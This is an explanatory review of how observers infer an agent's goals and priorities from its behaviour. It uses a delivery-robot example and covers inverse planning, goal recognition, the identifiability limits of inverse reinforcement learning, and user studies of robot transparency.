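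Sixteen people rated what the student wanted and what he had believed in 73 such scenarios. The full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with their ratings of his desires and at 0.78 with their ratings of his beliefs. Removing parts of the model lowered both correlations. They fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs in a version where the student always knew where the trucks were, and to 0.75 and 0.10 in a version where walking took no effort.

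The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far space and coming back. The model's 0.91 for desires comes mostly from telling these types apart, because within a type its predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings. Another model that used only the direction of movement, with its weights fitted to the ratings, did as well on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62).

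In a second experiment, participants couldn't see where three food carts were and inferred their locations from the path of someone looking for lunch. The full model's inferences correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement-only model. People can therefore learn about the world as well as the agent by watching what the agent does. Someone who sees a delivery robot turn back from a corridor might reasonably conclude that something is blocking it.

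The delivery robot's actions are weaker evidence of its priorities if the robot can be mistaken. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it wrongly believes its destination has a charger. A reserve-first robot with that belief would usually set off, so the overall chance that a reserve-first robot delivers in the informative case rises from 0.12 to 0.27. One delivery now raises the probability that the robot is task-first to only 0.76.

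### Separating cost from reward

The version of the food truck model that left out effort failed because people take effort into account. They seem to treat the value of an action as its reward minus the effort it takes, and to draw conclusions about both. A robot that ignores a charger two floors away may care little about its battery, or it may find the trip too much effort. If it ignores a charger right beside it, effort is a much less plausible reason. An observer who wants to know how much a robot values a full battery should therefore watch what it does when charging takes little effort.

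*The Naïve Utility Calculus*, by Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, proposes that people understand one another as intuitive utility maximisers from a young age. *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, by Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, applies the idea to children and argues that the calculus covers both what holds for every agent and what is particular to one. A long corridor, for example, drains every robot's battery, but it is a greater drain on a worn one. A modelling paper with the same main title as the first, *The naïve utility calculus*, tested people's judgements about agents moving through scenes with several sources of cost and reward. A model that inferred costs and rewards jointly fitted those judgements better than one that inferred only a goal.

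### Plan recognition

Machines can infer goals from actions too, a task called goal or plan recognition in automated planning. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard formulation to work by Ramírez and Geffner in 2009 and 2010. Ramírez and Geffner showed that an ordinary planning program can also recognise goals. For each candidate goal, the program solves two planning problems, one for the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and one for the most efficient plan that doesn't. The observed actions count in favour of the goal if the plan that includes them is more efficient.

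Suppose the delivery robot turns left at a junction. The shortest route to the charger is 10 metres if it turns left and 20 metres if it doesn't, while the parcel's destination is 15 metres away in either direction. A robot heading for the charger would almost certainly turn left, but one making the delivery could go either way, so the turn makes the charger the more probable goal.

Planning can take a lot of computation, and this method needs two plans for every candidate goal. Gusmão and colleagues describe a faster alternative by Pereira and colleagues that relies on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. For example, a robot delivering a parcel has to pick it up and put it down in the right room, whichever route it takes. The program finds approximate landmarks for each goal in advance, then ranks the goals by the share of their landmarks it has observed.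 But because it ignores the cost of a plan, it also ignores what an agent gave up by choosing one route over another.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Plan recognition chooses from a list of goals, but priorities are often a matter of degree. A robot might accept a five-minute delay to protect its battery but not a half-hour one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour, including how heavily it weights each priority.

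Suppose an observer knows that the delivery robot loses one point for each minute a parcel is late, but not how many points it loses for ending up with little charge in a room without a charger. One day, recharging would take 30 minutes and the robot leaves at once. If it chose the better option, the penalty must be less than 30 points. Another day, a fast charger would take ten minutes and the robot recharges, so the penalty must be more than 10. Seeing what the robot does when charging takes 20 minutes would halve the remaining range.

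These limits assume that the robot never makes a mistake. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* describes a version that allows for mistakes, in which a robot infers what a person wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. It assumes that the probability of a person's sequence of actions rises exponentially with the reward the sequence would earn under those weights, then updates by Bayes' rule. The calculation is the same as in the delivery example, with weights in place of the two rules.

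Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent behaves as it would if nobody were trying to learn from it. People who know that a robot is learning from them act differently, because they try to teach it. Robots can likewise choose actions that reveal their goals to human observers, but an observer who mistakes such a demonstration for ordinary behaviour could draw the wrong conclusion.

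### Habits that look like mistakes

Real departures from the best action often follow a pattern, but noisy rationality treats them all as random error. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either the grocery shop, to the north-east, or work, to the south-east. Going north first or east first is equally quick for the shop, but this person always goes north, through a park. If they set off east, an observer who knows only the map will think the two destinations equally likely, whereas one who also knows the habit will think work more likely.

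The GRAIL program learns such habits from examples. For each candidate goal, it trains a separate policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) on recordings of agents pursuing that goal. It then compares each policy's predictions with the first part of a new path and picks the goal whose policy fits best.

Elhadad and colleagues simulated the park example on a small grid with two goals. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications and is 1 when there are none. GRAIL scored 1 using only the first 20% to 40% of each path, while an earlier method, which had learned for itself how to reach each goal, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The test favoured GRAIL, because the researchers gave the simulated agents a habit opposite to the one the earlier method had learned, and only GRAIL was given examples of it. The result still shows how badly an observer can do with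 a forward model that is reasonable but wrong for the agent being observed.

GRAIL's advantage shrank when agents had no such habit and took the shortest path. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.92 and the earlier method 0.87. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, the earlier method scored higher, at 0.80 to 0.73.

An observer could in principle use the same approach to learn priorities, training one policy on recordings of task-first robots and another on recordings of reserve-first ones. The recordings would have to include low-battery trips to rooms without a charger, because otherwise the two policies would be the same.

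### Asking a language model

Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise goals without examples or special training. Each model received a formal description of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan, and had to score every goal. The problems ranged from stacking blocks to moving packages by lorry, and had about 14 candidate goals on average. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the method ranked the true goal first or joint first.

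| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible, which in Bayesian terms means it hardly updated its prior. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, for example by naming a block as important and then ignoring it.

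GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark method when evidence is scarce, but much of that lead comes from picking more goals as joint favourites. With 10% of the actions, it averaged 4.9 joint favourites, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. On a measure that penalises long lists, the landmark method scored 39% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 28%.

GPT-OSS-20B also beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests. This may be partly because it worked for longer, producing roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The required answer format put the scores before the explanation, which would have hurt a model that reasoned little before answering. The comparison doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 could have done if it had reasoned for longer.

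### How much of the path does an observer need?

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is heading for. The pedestrians have lasting preferences for certain kinds of place, and some wrongly believe that particular places are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier trips, then combines these estimates with the current path to predict the destination.

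The network's first choice of destination for the pedestrian was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 59% after nine-tenths. Guessing at random would be right about 4% of the time, and choosing the pedestrian's most frequent past destination was right 12% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly, to 56%, when the network had the whole path as input, because it averages over all the steps and gives little weight to where the path ends.

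For comparison, the researchers ran a Bayesian inverse planner that assumed pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, as the simulated ones did. Halfway along the path, it identified the correct destination 35% of the time, about as often as the network, but it reached 93% when it saw the full path. So even an observer with an accurate model of how pedestrians choose routes would be wrong about the destination roughly two times in three at the halfway point.

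Each step a robot takes towards its destination adds a little evidence about where it is going, so an observer's guesses become more accurate along the path. Evidence about its priorities doesn't build up this way. Once the delivery robot, at 30% battery, has left for a room without a charger, watching the rest of the trip adds little, and the observer has to wait for another choice of the same kind.

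The network was much worse at inferring beliefs than preferences. Its F1 score for identifying which places a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed was only 0.33. Removing the part that estimated beliefs changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the part that estimated preferences lowered accuracy substantially. The main clue to a false belief was that a pedestrian had stopped visiting a place, which takes many trips to notice. With the delivery robot, the equivalent clue would be that it has stopped recharging before low-battery trips to a certain room. Its priorities may have changed, or it may now believe that the room has a charger.

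## Why can different priorities produce the same behaviour?

An observer who sees the delivery robot recharge can often explain it in several ways, each of which may fit everything the observer has seen. The observer can tell these explanations apart by testing the robot in a situation where they predict different actions. If no such situation exists, further observation won't help distinguish them.

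### Many reward functions, one behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that a key difficulty is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero for everything always fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is harmless, since a robot that loses two points per minute of delay and 40 for a low battery has the same priorities as one that loses one point and 20.

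Other changes make the priorities look quite different. In potential shaping, a designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adjusts the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Suppose the stop is a charger and $\gamma$ is 0.9 per step. The designer adds 90 points for driving onto the charger and subtracts 100 for driving from there to the destination. When the robot decides whether to stop, the penalty comes one step after the bonus, so it counts as 90 and cancels the bonus. Once on the charger, the robot has to leave to finish the job, so the penalty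 can't change its choice there either. It behaves exactly as before, although anyone who read the new reward function might think charging was its main goal.

Under noisy rationality, an observer also can't separate the size of the rewards from the amount of noise, which $\beta$ sets. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so strong preferences pursued erratically look the same as weak ones pursued consistently. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong $\beta$ matters little, because it rescales the inferred rewards without changing how they rank different ways of behaving.

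An agent's mistakes can help the observer. A robot that never errs shows only which option is best, whereas one that errs more often when two options are close in value also shows how close they are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noisily rational behaviour, with $\beta$ known, determines the reward function except for potential shaping and a change they call redistribution. Redistribution is possible when an action has an uncertain result, because only the average reward affects the choice. If a charger is free half the time, a robot that gets 20 points for finding it free and nothing for finding it occupied will act like one that gets 10 points either way.

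### When a belief looks like a priority

Testing other battery levels may not distinguish a reserve-first robot from a task-first one that overestimates how much battery a trip will use. Suppose the trip uses 20% of the battery, but the task-first robot expects it to use 35%. The table gives the lowest battery level at which each robot sets off.

| Robot | Its estimate of the trip | No charger at destination | Charger at destination |
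|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Task-first | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Reserve-first | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Reserve-first | 35% | 50% | 35% |

When there is no charger at the destination, the mistaken task-first robot and the well-informed reserve-first robot act alike at every battery level, because overestimating the trip by 15 points has the same effect as keeping 15 points in reserve. The two robots differ only when the destination has a charger. In that case, at 30% battery, the reserve-first robot sets off while the mistaken one still recharges.

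Longer trips might also distinguish them, depending on the kind of mistake. For a trip that uses 40%, the reserve-first robot leaves at 55%. A robot that overestimates every trip by three-quarters would wait for 70%, but one that always adds 15 points would also leave at 55%.

An owner who wants the robot to leave sooner needs to know which explanation is right. Correcting the estimate would make the mistaken robot leave sooner, but it would not change the behaviour of the reserve-first robot, whose estimate is already correct.

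### Strict rules and trade-offs

The reserve-first rule is strict, because no delay is long enough to override it. Another robot might weigh the reserve against the delay, with a 20-point penalty for a low battery, as in the colleague's points calculation.

Suppose both robots are at 30% charge, the destination has no charger and recharging takes ten minutes. With an ordinary parcel, the second robot would lose 10 points for the delay, and both recharge. With urgent medicine, it would lose 30, so it leaves at once while the strict robot still recharges.

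Watching more ordinary parcel deliveries under these conditions won't distinguish the possible priorities. Each recharge shows only that the penalty for a low battery is more than 10 points. A recharge before delivering urgent medicine would show that the penalty is more than 30, but a robot with a penalty of 50 and one with a strict rule would both recharge. A strict rule has the same effect as a penalty too large for any delay to outweigh, so no number of recharges can fully confirm it, although one clear exception can refute it. A hospital that has watched only ordinary deliveries doesn't know whether its robot will delay urgent medicine to recharge.

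### Inference without assuming rationality

All these comparisons assume that the robot chooses actions that serve its goals reasonably well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. The observer knows the agent's behaviour $\pi$ in every situation and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

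Every possible reward function passes this test. For any $R$, the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores the rewards and always outputs $\pi$. The usual remedy when too many explanations fit is to prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- a reward function that is zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores it;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
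- a reward of −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.

A programmer who has a description of the behaviour could write any of these in a few more lines. Anyone can also take a sensible pair of goals and planning method and reverse both, so that the agent wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. The reserve-first robot would then be trying to run its battery flat, but planning so badly that it always fails.

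More data can't show whether an agent is choosing the best actions for its priorities or has the opposite priorities and is choosing the worst actions for them, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these.

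The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible pairs are more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give mostly qualitative reasons for it, such as the amount of detail in human biases. But each absurd pair contains a full description of the behaviour, and the shortest such description might be the true planner applied to the true rewards. In that case the absurd pairs would be no simpler than the true one. This seems quite likely for a delivery robot, whose program may consist of a route planner and a short rule about reserves. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it needs little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity favours the true pair only slightly.

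Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. They supposed that a person plans the same way across many tasks, so evidence from one task helps with the others. They acknowledged that the reversed explanation still fits, so they added another assumption, such as that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows the rewards for some tasks.

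A more everyday objection is that it is usually obvious what other people want. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* concedes this, which makes the result look highly theoretical. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. An observer of a delivery robot also has evidence besides its behaviour. A company built it to deliver parcels and would hardly sell one that pursued the opposite goal, so I think the observer can safely reject the reversed explanation. It is much harder to justify the exact assumptions an inference needs about how the robot plans.

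### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

Some wrong assumptions about an agent's rationality harm the inference more than others. The 2022 paper by Skalse and Abate shows that if an observer assumes perfect rationality, any departure from it can invalidate the inference. An observer who instead assumes noisy rationality can still work out which behaviour would be best for the agent, even if the agent's mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern, as long as the agent takes the best actions more often than any others.

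Neither model is reliable if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a reward function similar to the true one, as they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all behaviours identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor, the observer can't be sure that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one.

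Suppose the observer in the charger example assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the robot's is 0.95. The 100-point penalty for leaving the charger then counts as 95 when the robot decides whether to stop. The bonus is only 90, so the robot loses five points by stopping. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, it would lose 5,000 points, enough to outweigh everything else in the reward function. At 0.9 the bonus and penalty would still cancel exactly, so the observer would think that reward functions with and without them fit the robot's behaviour equally well, although they lead to very different choices at 0.95.

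Mistakes about the effects of actions cause similar problems. In another example, an agent moves around a slippery grid, where a step to the right may also carry it diagonally up or down. Two reward functions can give each action the same average reward on this grid, so watching the agent there can't show which one it has. Yet if the grid weren't slippery, one would reward moving right and the other would reward moving left.

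Even an observer with the correct model faces this problem when conditions change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a reward function inferred in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another if actions have different effects there or the discount factor differs. Fitting a new battery to the delivery robot would be such a change.

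These are worst-case results, so one counterexample is enough to break a guarantee, even if it uses rewards no sensible designer would choose, such as giving a robot 90,000 points for docking and taking away 100,000 for leaving. Skalse and Abate accept that considering only plausible reward functions could help, provided the true one is among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced those errors. Improving a model of behaviour is therefore still worthwhile in practice, even though it will never be exact.

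### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Someone who knows exactly what a robot is trying to achieve may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated the limits of such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of causal mechanisms that determine the outcome of each decision, and that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where people have observed it. The observer knows how each decision turned out in that setting, but can't see the agent's world model.

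Now someone changes the setting by fixing a condition that used to vary. The observer considers every world model that fits the data, and can rule out a decision only if some alternative does better in all of them. When outcomes are simply good or bad and the agent has no other information about the case, the test reduces to this:

$$P_d(z, \text{good}) + P_{d^*}(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

Here $z$ is the condition that will now always hold. The first term is the share of all cases under decision $d$ in which the condition already held and the outcome was good. The second is the share of all cases under $d^*$ in which it already held and the outcome was bad. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the agent will not choose $d^*$. The threshold is so high because the observer can't know what the agent thinks would have happened in the cases where the condition didn't hold, and so has to allow for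 the worst outcome under $d$ and the best under $d^*$.

Bellot and colleagues apply the test to a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original data, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure, and another drug will now bring everyone to that level. Among those 40%, A always worked and B worked half the time. The sum for ruling out B is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and for ruling out A it is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so the observer can't rule out either. Two world models fit the data equally well. In one, A would work for 80% of patients on this drug and B for 20%. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The second model is possible because patients who already had that blood pressure may differ from those who reach it with a drug.

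No set of outcomes could have given a different answer here. Each term in the sum is at most the share of cases in which the condition held. So if the decision doesn't affect the condition, the observer can rule something out only if the condition held in more than half of the cases.

Suppose an owner removes the chargers from every room the delivery robot visits. Past records for rooms without chargers show that low-battery trips turned out well 90% of the time if the robot recharged first and badly 80% of the time if it left at once. If 90% of rooms already had no charger, the sum is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.8) = 1.53, and the observer can be sure that the robot won't leave at once. If only 40% had none, the sum is 0.68 and the observer can't be sure, because the robot might believe that the rooms that used to have chargers are safer for some other reason, such as being closer. The calculation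 also needs records of both choices, so it can't be done for a robot that never breaks its rule.

Without data, the AI's expected advantage from choosing treatment A over B could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, although the observer still can't tell which treatment the AI expects to be better. If the AI's beliefs are only roughly right, the range grows to between −0.55 and 0.88 in one version of the example. Observations from several settings can narrow the range, as can knowledge of the causes involved. But if the AI learns that something has changed without learning how, the range returns to −1 to 1.

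Robots may be more predictable than this suggests, because the bounds apply to an observer who knows nothing about the mechanisms inside the agent's world model. An engineer who knows how the delivery robot estimates its battery use could predict much more.

### Choosing situations that separate the explanations

An observer can test rival explanations by working out what each one predicts in situations they can arrange, then choosing the situations where the predictions differ. The table compares the predictions for four versions of the delivery robot. The trip uses 20% of the battery, and recharging first takes ten minutes.

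| Situation | Task-first | Task-first, thinks trip uses 35% | Strict reserve-first | Weighted trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, ordinary parcel, no charger at destination | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |
| 30%, ordinary parcel, no charger at destination | Delivers | Recharges | Recharges | Recharges |
| 30%, ordinary parcel, charger at destination | Delivers | Recharges | Delivers | Delivers |
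| 30%, urgent medicine, no charger at destination | Delivers | Recharges | Recharges | Delivers |

The three tests at 30% together produce a different pattern for each robot, but no two of them are enough to tell all the robots apart. Repeating each test reduces errors caused by a robot departing from its rule. If a robot follows its rule 88% of the time, one trial will mislead the observer 12% of the time, but the majority result of three trials will do so only 4% of the time.

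Varying the situation can help an observer infer an agent's priorities. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this for agents with a certain kind of noisy rationality. Watching such agents pursue the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about what that function is. The observer still has to know how the agent plans and how each environment works.

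Testing an agent when its beliefs are known also helps. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards would help show which explanation is right. Similarly, an observer could first send the delivery robot on the trip with a full battery, so that it can measure how much charge the trip uses. If it still recharges at 30% afterwards, a bad estimate is a less likely reason, at least if its program learns from such measurements.

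If two explanations always predict the same actions, observers can't tell them apart by choosing different situations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that new data can never change their relative probability. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the robot, but it does matter to an engineer who wants to copy the robot's priorities into a machine with a different planner, because a reversed reward function would make that machine do the opposite.

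The engineer could look inside the program instead. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two possible algorithms for Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and another that uses Bob's behaviour, and reading them makes her aim clear. They add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A setting called "minimum reserve" in the delivery robot's code is evidence of a reserve rule only if the program uses it to decide when to leave.

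## How well do people do when they only watch?

An engineer can look for a robot's priorities in its code, but most people who meet a robot can only watch it. Several research teams have measured how much people learn from watching by asking them what a robot was doing and why, then comparing their answers with its program. Some teams also asked people how well they thought they understood the robot, and their confidence often didn't match their accuracy.

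### The R5 robot

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) ran two experiments with R5, a cheap robot on tracks that searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. It steers using distance and body-heat sensors. Its program has six drives, each with a priority and a condition that must hold before the drive can take control. When the condition for a higher-priority drive is met, that drive interrupts whatever the robot is doing. The table lists the drives from highest to lowest priority.

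| Drive | When it can take control | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is close and the robot isn't busy confirming that it has found a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because the robot is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head isn't scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
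| Detect Human | The robot has travelled some way since it last found a person, there is an obstacle ahead and it senses heat | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get the person to walk about in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up something very close | Backs off and turns |
| Roam | The robot isn't sleeping | Wanders, steering around obstacles |

R5's closest equivalent to the delivery robot's recharging rule is sleep, which is harder to work out. Its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot sleeps, so sleep ranks first only after enough time has passed. Even then, the robot sleeps only near an obstacle, because someone could trip over it in the middle of an open floor.

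Suppose R5 passes the same wall twice, ten minutes apart. It might roam past the first time and shut down the second, although nothing in the room has changed. To understand why, an observer would need to know how long ago R5 last slept. Without knowing that, they could easily conclude that the wall made it stop.

### Watching with and without a display

In the online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen that contained various objects and a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also included a live display of the robot's program, which lit up each drive as it became active. Nobody explained the display to them. The researchers had matched the two groups for programming experience and gender.

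Participants then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher marked each answer 0, 1 or 2, without knowing which group it came from. The question about stopping turned out to be ambiguous, so the researchers left it out, which made the maximum total score 6.

In the other experiment, the robot spent three days as an exhibit at a science centre in Bristol. Fifty-five adults watched it for at least three minutes and answered the same questions on paper while it was still running. A large monitor by the pen showed the live display to 27 of them and was off for the other 28. A visitor's group depended on when they came, but the groups were fairly similar.

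| | Only watched | Watched with the display |
|---|---|---|
| Online: average accuracy | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Online: said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Science centre: average accuracy | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Science centre: said they understood the robot's objective | 50% | 89% |

People who only watched got less than a third of the available points in both experiments. The display raised scores by about one and a half points each time, and both improvements were statistically significant. Scores also varied more among people who had the display, which suggests that it helped some of them a lot and others hardly at all.

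Online, the display nearly doubled accuracy but barely changed the share of people who said they understood the robot's objective. At the science centre, that share rose sharply along with accuracy. Among people who only watched, the online group and the visitors were almost equally accurate, but 68% of the online group said they understood the objective, compared with 50% of the visitors. These groups had only 22 and 28 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

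The confidence question covered only the robot's objective, while the accuracy score also covered the lights and the person. Someone could therefore be right to answer yes and still score badly overall. Wortham and colleagues also report only group averages, so their results don't show whether the people who said yes were the ones who scored well.

The maximum possible score in the science-centre study is also unclear. The researchers reworded the question about stopping and say that they included it this time, which should have raised the maximum to 8, but the paper still gives the scale as 0 to 6. An average of 3.52 is 59% if the maximum is 6 and 44% if it is 8. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham reports that none of his experiments produced an average accuracy above 59%, which fits a maximum of 6. The comparison between the groups holds with either maximum.

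That comparison is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Because a single marker gave each answer one of three possible marks, we can't tell whether someone else would have been stricter, but a lenient marker who doesn't know which group an answer came from should be equally lenient to both. A bigger worry is that the display included the names of the drives. A participant who read "Detect Human" on the screen could write that the robot was looking for people and earn full marks without understanding anything about how it behaved.

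The three questions in the online score didn't cover R5's priorities, such as whether sleeping ranked above greeting a person, or what would make it switch between them. Participants wouldn't have learned much about this from the display, since it mainly showed which drive was active and left out the lower levels of the program. The experiments measured how well people understood what R5 was for, and people who can't work that out are unlikely to know how it settles conflicts.

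### How people got R5 wrong

Some of the wrong answers were quite elaborate and matched none of the robot's six drives. One participant thought the robot was making a 3D map of the area and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Others suggested it was gathering information about the room's dimensions or looking for certain colours.

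All of these people had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Most had also seen the live display, according to *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier report on the online experiment. Wortham and colleagues found that many people thought the robot had far more complex aims and abilities than it did.

The bucket and the picture were just objects in the robot's surroundings. Participants seem to have built their explanations from whatever was in view and from what they already believed about robots. A robot that wanders about and turns its head from side to side does look as though it is mapping the room. In terms of inverse planning, participants were choosing among candidate goals that often didn't include the true one, and watching for longer wouldn't necessarily have led them to consider it.

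The answers about sleep are the most relevant to batteries. In the online experiment, only one person realised that the question about stopping referred to R5's longer shutdowns, even though the display highlighted the Sleep drive every time. This was partly because the wording was ambiguous, as R5 also stops briefly to scan. For the science centre, the researchers asked why the robot stopped "when all its lights go out", which identified the longer shutdowns. Six of the 55 adults answered correctly.

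Wortham and colleagues don't say how many of those six had the display. Even so, this is a rare test of whether people can recognise that a robot has stopped to save its battery, and most participants couldn't. Predicting when R5 would next go to sleep would have been harder.

R5 is a simple machine, and people would presumably find a robot with more drives harder to understand. But R5's job is unfamiliar and its appearance gives few clues to what it does, whereas people watching a robot vacuum cleaner would know what it was for.

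### Ranking an agent's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tests priorities more directly. Its simulated agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to favour the actions that earn it the most reward. Four of the agents drove a car on a busy motorway and earned points for speeding up, changing lanes and being in the right-hand lane. The points differed from car to car. One, for example, got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right.

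The researchers asked 127 people to compare these aims two at a time and say which one the car put first, or whether it was indifferent. Each correct answer earned 10 cents. Some participants watched short videos of the car. Others saw still images with bar charts that showed the car's estimate of how much of each kind of reward each possible action would bring.

The researchers also varied which moments people saw. Some people saw moments picked at random from the car's driving, which were mostly routine. Others saw decisive moments, where the car expected a much better result from its best action than from its worst. For the car that put speeding up slightly ahead of changing lanes, people judged its priorities correctly this often:

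| | Random moments | Decisive moments |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 18% | 26% |
| Still images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

A random guess among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so the people who watched videos did no better than chance. One likely reason is that a car in traffic has to change lanes to go faster, so a car that mainly prioritises speed would look much like one that mainly prioritises lane changes.

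Septon and colleagues singled out this hard case because the two priorities were close. But the bars also improved accuracy significantly on average across all four cars. Showing people decisive moments made no significant difference on the motorway overall.

Choosing decisive moments did help in another experiment, in which 159 people judged three agents that played the arcade game Pacman. One agent slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills. Among people who watched only videos, 12% identified this preference from random moments and 30% from decisive ones. Among those who also saw the bars, 20% and 31% did. Most people in every group missed the preference. Choosing decisive moments helped more than adding the bars did, whereas for the car the bars had helped more.

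The bars had an unfair advantage in these experiments because participants had to rank the same rewards that the bars measured, so the bars nearly gave them the answer. Septon and colleagues accept that the task may have suited the bars too well. People who can read a ranking off a chart may not be able to predict what the car will do next. But participants did poorly with video alone, and that result doesn't depend on the bars.

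Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On the motorway, average confidence was above the midpoint in every group and didn't differ between groups. People who had only watched the car were as sure of their answers as people who had seen the bars, although they were wrong more often. Confidence was therefore not a good guide to accuracy, and asking people whether they understood could not have replaced the test.

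### What a voice or a costume changes

A screen isn't much use on a robot that people meet in passing. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) instead had the robot announce each behaviour aloud as its program selected it. People understood this robot significantly better than a silent one, and the improvement was about as large as with the live display. The voice had no significant effect on how they felt about the robot.

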